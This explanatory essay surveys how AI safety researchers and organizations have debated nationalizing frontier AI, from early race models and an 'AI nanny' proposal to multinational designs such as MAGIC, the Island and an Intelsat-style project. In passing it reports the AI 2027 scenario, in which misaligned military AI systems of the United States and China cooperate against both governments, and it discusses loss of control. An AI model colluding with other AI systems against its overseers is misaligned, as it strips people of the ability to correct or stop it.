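# How AI Safety Researchers and Organizations Divide on Nationalizing Frontier AI

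## What nationalizing frontier AI could mean, and who is debating it

Nationalizing frontier AI means that a state takes ownership or direct command of the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Frontier AI" covers both those systems and the companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, followed by a group of Chinese firms. Private shareholders own these companies. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared governance options in a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he knew of no national government that ran its own frontier project, at least not openly. He treats state ownership as a proposal that governments could still adopt or reject.

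In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to build frontier AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as evidence that many Americans now see a race with China already under way. Researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI have long argued over who should build frontier systems. Some want a government project, provided that it uses its advantage to proceed carefully. Others think such a project would be among the most dangerous things a government could do.

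### Terms

Most of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, but its exact definition varies. Rendall and colleagues require that it do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* defines it as covering essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A later Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), drops the word "cognitive", which seems to bring in physical labour, and requires that the system work more cheaply than people do. Researchers who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be using different definitions.

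Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. People worry most about reaching it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which help more with the next generation, until progress that once took years takes months. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of such self-improvement in current systems. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would at least slow the economic effects.

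Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody yet knows how to inspect a model's goals directly, so researchers who expect an intelligence explosion care a great deal about having time to test and repair systems along the way. Whether a developer has that time depends on its lead over its nearest rival. A three-month lead means little in most industries, but if AI research speeds up enough, three months might separate a superintelligence from a useful assistant. A developer could also slow down while still ahead and use the time for safety work.

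### Degrees of state involvement

Ownership is a poor guide to who controls a company. The US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Boeing, yet Bostrom points out that it controls such firms more tightly than almost any others. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff in their plants, and can use the Defense Production Act to require them to fill its orders first. Conversely, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) discusses non-voting public stakes of 1 to 5 percent in AI companies, which would make the state a part-owner with no control. It is therefore better to ask separately who owns the model, who decides on training and release, and who can stop the work.

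| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who decides on training and release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Private shareholders | The company, within the law | The company, or a regulator with statutory power |
| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders, perhaps with a small public stake | The company, subject to state conditions and vetoes | The company, or the state through security, purchasing and export powers |
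| Public–private consortium | Private investors, perhaps alongside the state | The company and the government together | Either partner, if each holds a veto |
| National project | The state, or companies under its command | The national government | The same government |
| Multinational project | Member states, sometimes with private investors | Member states, by vote | A sufficient majority, or members with access to a shutdown mechanism |
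| Enforced halt | Nobody owns a new frontier model, because nobody may build one | Participating states, which set the limit | Participating states, which also decide when work resumes |

Regulation of a dangerous product usually includes a licence, independent tests before sale and an authority that can halt the activity. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the United States has none of these for frontier AI. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that the government relies on voluntary checks before release, but that in June 2026 it imposed export restrictions over a suspected weakness in Anthropic's Fable model, and the company temporarily withdrew access. The United States therefore already has part of the second arrangement in the table but lacks most of the first.

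In the second arrangement, soft nationalization, the state gains increasing control of private companies through many policies, without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lays out a plausible American sequence. The state first requires reports and model evaluations. It then makes some training runs and releases subject to its approval, and later draws the companies into classified work and secure facilities. It would seize them outright only if all this failed, or after a crisis. No single step has to look like nationalization, so it is hard to say when a regulated company has become an arm of the state. Kalash sees a further problem if the state also buys shares, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has reasons to go easy on the firm.

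In a public–private consortium, the government picks a partner and joins in its decisions. For example, in one version of Bostrom's proposal, the government licenses a single AGI corporation, lets it absorb its competitors and forbids others to compete, while investors from many countries keep their shares. Bostrom hopes the company and the government would each be strong enough to check the other. He would rather governments promise in advance not to nationalize, because foreign investors who fear confiscation have little reason to support the project and some reason to sabotage it.

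A national project goes further by having one government-led programme build the country's most advanced AI. Part of the case for it is security. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights without government help. A national project looks weakest in the last column of the table, because a legislature cannot stop a project it doesn't know about. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt's death.

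Several states could instead own or govern one programme jointly. In Forethought's 2026 design, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions on its own. Releasing model weights or choosing the goals to train into the system would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres to guard against an American takeover. Private companies would still develop the AI, under contract.

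The last arrangement is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, which Barnett and Scher (2025) propose in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It might last decades. It involves no nationalization but would require more of governments than any other arrangement. States would have to monitor specialized chips across borders and act against anyone who broke the moratorium. Because the political will for a halt is lacking, Barnett and Scher ask governments to build the legal and technical means of stopping first and decide later whether to stop.

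### Three dangers, and why they pull apart

Three dangers recur in nearly all of this writing. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. War between states could start because one side fears that the other's AI will soon make it unbeatable. Power concentration means that a few people gain lasting, unaccountable control through advanced AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists versions of all three as consequences of a race to superintelligence, with the undermining of liberal democracy as its version of power concentration. Rendall and colleagues' three dangers are war, loss of control, and being overtaken by a rival. Barnett and Scher add misuse, for example by terrorists who want a biological weapon.

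Much of the disagreement arises because lowering some of these risks can raise others. Suppose that five American companies are racing and the government merges them. The merged project no longer has to fear that a competitor will overtake it next month, so it can pause to test a worrying model. Bostrom concedes that a front-runner with close rivals may lose the race if it stops for safeguards. But the merger also puts a single organization in charge of the most powerful technology in the country and removes the rivals that might have checked it. Bostrom calculates that an American project would give 95.8 percent of the world's people no say, even under perfect democratic control at home.

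Beijing may see the merger as a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues call the result a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten another into taking steps of its own. AI makes the dilemma worse because states can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side has to guess what the other has. The most extreme outcome is preemption, in which a rival state sabotages or attacks a project to stop it before it succeeds.

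Tight security for model weights creates a similar conflict. It protects them from thieves and terrorists, but Barnett and Scher observe that great powers can restrain each other by threatening sabotage only if each can see what the other is building and reach it. Perfect secrecy would remove that restraint and might tempt a rival to strike early.

Barnett and Scher also rate four possible futures by risk. Continued private development under light regulation gets "high" for loss of control and misuse, and "mid" for war and the entrenchment of a harmful regime. A US national project lowers misuse to "low" but raises war and entrenchment to "high", and loss of control stays "high". Only a halt gets "low" for all three of loss of control, misuse and war, and it still gets "mid" for entrenchment. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favour a halt, not measurements. Supporters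 of a national project would object most to its "high" rating for loss of control, since they want to end the domestic race in order to reduce that risk.

Power could also become concentrated if AI stays in private hands. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, particularly in an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country" (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*). If he is right, the objection that nationalization concentrates power is incomplete unless critics also explain what would happen to that power without nationalization.

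### Who the disputants are

The people in this debate know one another, cite one another and sometimes change employers, so the groups below have soft edges.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, worked mostly on the technical problem of alignment until 2023. It then turned towards policy and public communication because it believed the world was about to build superintelligence without having solved alignment. Barnett and Scher belong to its Technical Governance Team. Pause campaigns such as PauseAI share much of MIRI's alarm but work through protest and lobbying, and they have found allies in Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence in late 2026.

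A larger, looser circle formed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It includes Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be misaligned. Cotra's writing comes from the same circle. Many in it take the risk of extinction seriously but doubt that governments will agree to a halt, so they compare imperfect plans.

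Forethought has close ties to that circle through the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, but it has given unusual attention to power concentration. Its 2026 paper tentatively argues for a coalition of democracies over an American project, and lists concentration of power among its reservations. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In one version, the misaligned AI systems of the American and Chinese militaries cooperate against both governments. Kokotajlo wants the state to require large AI companies to slow down and to shift resources from autonomous AI development to customers and medical research, which would mean state power over the companies but not state ownership.

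Academics apply older theories to the subject. Rendall and colleagues draw on the study of arms races, and Katzke and Futerman treat the choice between racing and cooperating as a problem of trust between states. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, now writes more about how to design institutions.

The views of safety staff inside the companies are the hardest to establish, because much of what they think reaches the public second-hand. Inc. Russia reports that some OpenAI employees came to doubt the company's safety strategy after three safety researchers left. It also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described three possible futures to his staff: an international inspectorate, a joint laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and a single developer so dominant that it could deny computing power to the rest. Employees also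 have a lot to lose from state ownership. Bostrom sees it as an advantage of his own model that company leaders, personnel and investors might accept it more easily than a Manhattan Project.

Advocates in the wider political debate start from positions that predate AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for public ownership because he does not trust oligarchs with what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a free-market view and places the proposal in a long line of calls for political control of new technology.

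No known survey has asked AI safety researchers whether they favour nationalization; a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covered risk, timelines and priorities. Any account of their positions therefore relies on what they have chosen to write, and gives extra weight to those who write a lot. A paper published under an organization's name also may not reflect the organization's settled view. Barnett and Scher state that they speak for their team and not for MIRI as a whole, and Forethought's 2026 paper describes itself as closer to work in progress than to the group's usual publications.

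## Before 2023: early views on who should build AGI

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people outside a small circle of philosophers, programmers and enthusiasts discussed who should build AGI. Much of the circle's writing came from the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom directed at Oxford. For much of this period, there was no frontier AI company to nationalize. These writers asked whether governments would notice the technology in time, and whether it would be good if they did.

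Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) wrote the first comprehensive survey of the field's proposals, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. They sorted the proposals into actions for society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. The proposals for society ranged from doing nothing to abandoning the technology, with regulation of research in between. Anyone who thought safe design was the decisive problem had little reason to care who owned the laboratory, as long as the right people worked there.

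### Small teams, research grants and an AI guardian

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, held roughly that view. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he described how one might build an AI whose goals would stay good for humans while it rewrote its own code. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he compared strategies by how much cooperation they needed. Plans that a single defector could ruin seemed unworkable to him, and plans that needed a majority seemed slow and difficult. He put most hope in what one capable group could do by itself, with little role for governments. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis reported that the institute thought it infeasible to give up AI research and seemed to want the state not to intervene.

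McGinnis wanted the state to fund AI research. He was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called on scientists to give up research that could lead to machines beyond human control. McGinnis thought neither an international ban nor a domestic one would work. A nuclear bomb requires extensive infrastructure, but people could do AI research in a garage, so inspectors enforcing a treaty would not know where to look. If the United States stopped alone, rogue nations would have more reason to continue. He also trusted the United States and other advanced industrial countries to handle the dangers better than anyone else would.

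McGinnis's alternative was a grant programme like the one run by the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. He preferred grants to detailed rules, and probably to a prize, because officials could not yet say what a friendly AI would look like. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He hoped that its systems would keep a head start and help people contain less friendly ones. A modest grant programme seems unlikely to hold that lead against armed forces and companies with far larger budgets, and McGinnis admitted that his approach was not guaranteed to work.

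In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI soon, since it seemed to require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. He suggested first building something easier, an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would block dangerous technologies and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Meanwhile, humanity could work out what sort of intelligence explosion it wanted.

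Goertzel argues that nobody can practicably stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that humans will get worse at watching for this. He also claims that a guardian is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well. He thinks a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable, so the guardian has to step down. His journal article of the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a permanent version too. His argument depends most on the claim that a guardian is easier to build, and that claim drew the most damaging reply. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, argued in 2012 that programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of Friendly AI anyway to make a guardian safe.

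Goertzel saw two ways to install the guardian. One party could do it without anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they ever had. He expected cooperation to get easier once leaders understood the risks. He also addressed the worry that the developers would hide an override that made the system obey them alone, replying that others who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password. That threat might frighten a small company, but a government that built the guardian under its own army's protection would have much less to fear, so his reply fails in the most dangerous case. He also suggested an open, international and democratic process, which is closer to what later advocates of a multinational project wanted.

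Goertzel did not treat the guardian as the only answer. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) denied that humanity had to choose between throttling AGI and developing it recklessly. Their open-source approach, which would make the code available to everyone, is nearly the opposite of a secret state project.

### An AI Manhattan Project

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, took governments more seriously as builders of AGI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) starts from a dispute about regulation. Some authors wanted rules to slow AI down so that people had time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined the limits of this comparison between controlling AI and controlling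 nuclear weapons.

Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in an extended abstract. They thought a country slightly behind in drone technology could still deter an attack with its older weapons, so better drones would not upset the balance between great powers. An intelligence explosion, however, might let the leading state safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months alone with advanced systems, then use those systems to speed up its research. Rivals who were months behind could then be many generations behind in technology.

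The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up with the United States, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Shulman and Armstrong reasoned that if AI projects were similarly spread out, the leader could lock in a monopoly far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear one. States that distrusted their rivals, or wanted the monopoly for themselves, would therefore push AI research hard and insist on government control of any system that could set off an intelligence explosion.

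Shulman and Armstrong also saw a danger in AI development that the builders of the atomic bomb had largely avoided. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists informally calculated whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and judged it extremely improbable. A more formal study came only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the episode tells us little about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk, because the estimated risk was so low. With AI, the risk might be substantial. Everyone would share the harm of an accident while the winner of the race kept most of the gains, and the states most optimistic or careless about the danger would be more likely to lead.

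This gave states more reason to agree on controls than they had with nuclear weapons, but it also made an agreement harder to enforce. AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both very intrusively across whole countries. A state that cheated successfully might be strong enough to ignore any punishment. Shulman and Armstrong thought enforcement might still be possible if the first advanced systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then enforce safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" on the next steps. This argument contains much of the later case for using a lead to slow down, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for a US project. It also has the same main weakness, which is that the leader has to get through the first steps safely while still racing. Shulman and Armstrong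 also warned that a national monopoly could end in permanent totalitarianism.

Others expected governments to take over whether or not anybody recommended it. Brian Tomasik's essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* predicted that the US military would eventually confiscate an advanced project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", unless the military was already secretly ahead. He allowed for exceptions if progress was too sudden for anyone to react, or if the developers stayed hidden or moved to a country where nobody could seize their work. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that once governments took superhuman AI seriously, they would probably have more resources than any private company.

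### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express the worry about haste in a small mathematical model where *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down, and a weaker team can beat a stronger one by skimping on them.

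The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind which team succeeds if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues excluded values of *e* above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

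Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and now its AI is riskier by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

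*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or total safety if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium: no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

When *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Teams that are equally reckless by temperament take more risks when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win the race if it does nothing and so has less to lose.

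The table uses the paper's formulas for the same two numbers of teams, still with *µ* = 1, and adds the cases where teams know their own capability or every team's.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

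In every column, safety is highest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a slightly lower safety level then gives a team only a slightly better chance of winning. When capabilities are public, a team just behind the leader can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. The leader can see this too, so it cuts first. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A large margin lets the leader be careful, but the average margin is only a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks because they know they will lose otherwise.

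Bostrom returned to the subject a few years later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the later strategic effects complex. He thought sharing safety methods was good on almost any view, but sharing source code or research results could narrow the gap between competitors at the worst moment. This complicates arms control, which usually tries to calm rivals by letting them see what the others have. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy may lower the risk in their model but make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

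Their most practical advice was to encourage teams to merge. In the first and third rows of the table, adding teams never improves the outcome. It can help only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is one of the weak teams that gamble.

The formula does not by itself support a national project. In the no-information case, the risk depends on *e* × *n*, enmity times the number of teams, so having fewer teams lowers the risk only if enmity doesn't rise enough to offset this. Suppose two governments absorb five companies with an enmity of 0.4 into rival national projects, and enmity rises to 1. The product is still 2, and at *µ* = 1 the chance of disaster is still 50 percent. A merger across borders could reduce both enmity and the number of teams.

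The model also leaves out some of the most important issues in the debate. A successful AI scores 1 for the team that builds it, whether that team shares the benefits or sets up a dictatorship, so the model doesn't account for power concentration. It has no regulator, and no team can stop halfway to look at what a rival is doing. Armstrong and colleagues listed several refinements, such as different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, and claimed only that the simple version gave useful insights. The model shows how careful people can end up taking large risks, but the percentages in the table are not real-world estimates.

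### Bostrom on collaboration and state control

Bostrom brought the race model to a much wider readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to an intelligence explosion, and that a powerful state might use espionage, theft or force to take projects elsewhere. If strong international institutions existed by then, they might take control instead.

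A government could intervene only if officials noticed a serious project early enough. Bostrom discussed whether intelligence agencies could do this, and thought it depended on what the work would need. A project with expensive equipment and famous scientists would be fairly easy to watch. A small group with an unusual idea and ordinary computers would be harder to find, and a government that regarded superintelligence as science fiction might not look at all. Bostrom was less confident than Tomasik that the military would intervene in time.

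He preferred collaboration because developers who work together have less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. They can also share ideas about how to control an AI, are less likely to end up in a violent conflict, and can spread the benefits more widely. Collaboration within a single country has some of these advantages, but it mostly fails to reduce the risk of conflict or spread the benefits more widely, because a national project excludes foreigners, who are the ones with reason to fight over it.

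Bostrom did not want governments to rush into a joint programme, because an early, well-funded one might bring superintelligence sooner. He proposed starting with a norm he called the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Individuals and organizations could adopt it voluntarily at first, and states could later write it into laws and treaties. For example, a company might promise to share any profits above a very high threshold. A company gives up almost nothing by promising this while the threshold is remote, so the promise is easy to obtain but hard to rely on. Bostrom's 2025 proposal would give foreign investors actual shares, and asks governments to renounce the nationalization he had predicted in 2014.

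### From theory to companies, 2018 to 2022

By 2018, some companies openly aimed to build AGI, and one of them, OpenAI, addressed the race problem in its charter. Published that April, the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In the race model, this clause reduces the number of competing teams when racing is most dangerous.

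The charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival qualifies and leaves the details to later agreements. A company that considers itself the most careful developer will rarely decide that a rival meets the test. The clause also doesn't specify whether the other project could be a government's. OpenAI could in principle have used it to join a state project, but the clause doesn't require this or give a government the power to demand help.

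In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that machine learning would unsettle economies and armed forces so much that states would have to act. They would support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talented researchers. His main example was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, leaving Britain's leading AI company under American ownership. Hogarth expected governments mostly to want to keep the industry at home, and they could do much of that without owning companies. In 2023 he proposed a multinational approach, which he called the "Island".

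Meanwhile, academics tried to turn the subject into a field of research. Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018. He divided the work into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance. Dafoe committed to few answers, but the agenda introduced political scientists who had not read the earlier papers to the race between states and ways to verify agreements.

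Jade Leung, who worked with Dafoe, asked the question directly in her 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* She looked for answers in how the state, firms and researchers had struggled for control of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. These cases are a useful corrective to the Manhattan Project, which nearly everyone had treated as the obvious precedent. In aerospace, the US government shaped the industry through its purchases. In cryptography, it tried to restrict strong encryption during the 1990s but largely gave way after companies and researchers resisted, which shows that a strategic technology can stay in private hands even when security agencies badly want to control it.

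### What the early writers had and lacked

These texts contain early versions of most of the later camps' views. Joy wanted to stop development, Shulman and Armstrong described a leader that slows down once it is safely ahead, and Bostrom wanted developers to collaborate across borders. McGinnis's trust in advanced industrial countries is an early form of the hope that democracies will build AGI first.

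The idea that a private company might itself compete to build AGI came late. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states, and a commenter on their abstract asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too, naming IBM. Tomasik imagined a private project, but only as something for the army to confiscate. None of these authors described soft nationalization.

Early writers also knew little about what building advanced AI would require. McGinnis imagined it being built in a garage, and Shulman and Armstrong listed its inputs as "skilled researchers and computing hardware," so verification looked close to impossible. Barnett and Scher can propose to monitor an international halt because frontier training now depends on large numbers of specialized chips. That dependence also makes a project easier for a rival to find and attack. Shulman and Armstrong considered a leader that disarms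 its rivals, but their abstract does not discuss a rival that attacks the leader's project first.

The largest omission from this early work was the risk that a government would abuse its power at home. Shulman and Armstrong gave permanent totalitarianism a single sentence, citing the economist Bryan Caplan. Goertzel gave only a few lines to his worry about a hidden override. None of them asked which officials would command a national project, how a court or legislature could restrain them, or what would happen if the head of government was the one who needed restraining.

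## From 2023: proposals for a multinational AGI project

Bostrom's argument for international collaboration stayed abstract for almost a decade. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, people began to propose details, including legal limits on how much computation a company could use.

### The Island, OpenAI's statement and a CERN for AI

Hogarth published his proposal in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic, but he had come to fear a race in which a few private companies made decisions for everyone. He wanted governments to treat narrow AI systems like new drugs, with trials before sale, and to treat AGI like research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts would try to build what he called God-like AI on the "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside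 networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal. The experts could sell a system "off-island" only when it was provably safe.

Hogarth supported turning the leading companies into an organization like CERN, which its member states run without a profit motive. He proposed that governments enforce the ban by regulating access to the newest chips. The companies were still waiting for those chips, so he thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control. He offered the Island as a thought experiment and did not settle who would decide that a system was provably safe. Since he also described alignment as essentially unsolved, a strict judge might never approve a system to leave the Island.

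A month later, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a statement called "Governance of superintelligence". They called for the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. They also expected that the largest efforts would need an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which could find them partly by tracking computing power and energy use. They did not say who would own a joint project or whether developers outside it would have to stop.

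Politicians took up both comparisons. Time reported that President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed a "CERN" or "IAEA" for AI in June 2023, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also wanted one. The IAEA inspects what others build, while CERN does its own research. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the 2026 design described below, William MacAskill distinguishes two kinds of "CERN for AI", a joint effort on AI safety alone and a project that builds AGI. Governments could fund a joint safety laboratory without owning any frontier model or banning anything. A project meant to be the only one building AGI needs a ban on rivals. CERN never needed one because hardly anyone else can afford a giant particle accelerator.

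### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, accepted this and built their proposal around the ban. Member states would set up MAGIC by treaty and support it collectively, and only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below a limit. The paper suggested 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. According to Hogarth's essay, the largest model of 2022 took about this much computation to train, so the limit would have frozen outside development roughly where it already stood. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue.

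Enforcement would begin with cloud computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs. Member states would order them to refuse any job above the limit, and would check on one another. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

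This works only as long as powerful models need enormous amounts of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms may let people build equally capable models with less computation, and would lower the limit over time to compensate. Each reduction would subject more universities and small firms to the ban, making it harder to enforce and less popular.

Inside the facility, researchers would first try to build models that matched existing ones in ability but were provably safe. They would then expand slowly, and stop if they could not prove the next system safe. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computing power, so that its researchers could do this without racing anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they hope to find, and that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on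 safety than one central laboratory. A single laboratory is also a single point of failure, because if its managers favoured a bad idea, no other laboratory would be testing alternatives. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, but each extra site would increase the risk of theft.

Membership creates a similar problem, because MAGIC needs nearly every country to respect the ban but can't show nearly every country how to build its models. The proposed answer is to seek broad participation in the ban, restrict the most sensitive research to a few members, and give all members a share of the benefits. Most states would then have to trust work they could not inspect. To show that large projects can keep secrets, Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak without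 the public learning its purpose. But Soviet spies infiltrated that project, and MAGIC would have most reason to fear theft by foreign intelligence services.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside the political feasibility of their proposal, but they imagine that the United States and a few other countries could first impose national moratoria, which would then become the basis for a treaty. They are encouraged by the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers of those chemicals could switch to a substitute, but a company that hopes to build AGI has no obvious substitute to sell. Under MAGIC, it would also have to give up the product before anyone has seen the damage.

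Later proposals required less agreement at the start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) described a partnership of "bridge powers" that would develop advanced AI together to preserve their sovereignty and gain more influence over global rules. Besides CERN, it cites Airbus, which several European countries set up partly to avoid depending on an American monopoly in airliners.

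### Intelsat, a precedent with American control

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought looked for a precedent that was commercial, strategically important and acceptable to Washington, and chose Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that AT&T would otherwise build a private network serving only rich countries.

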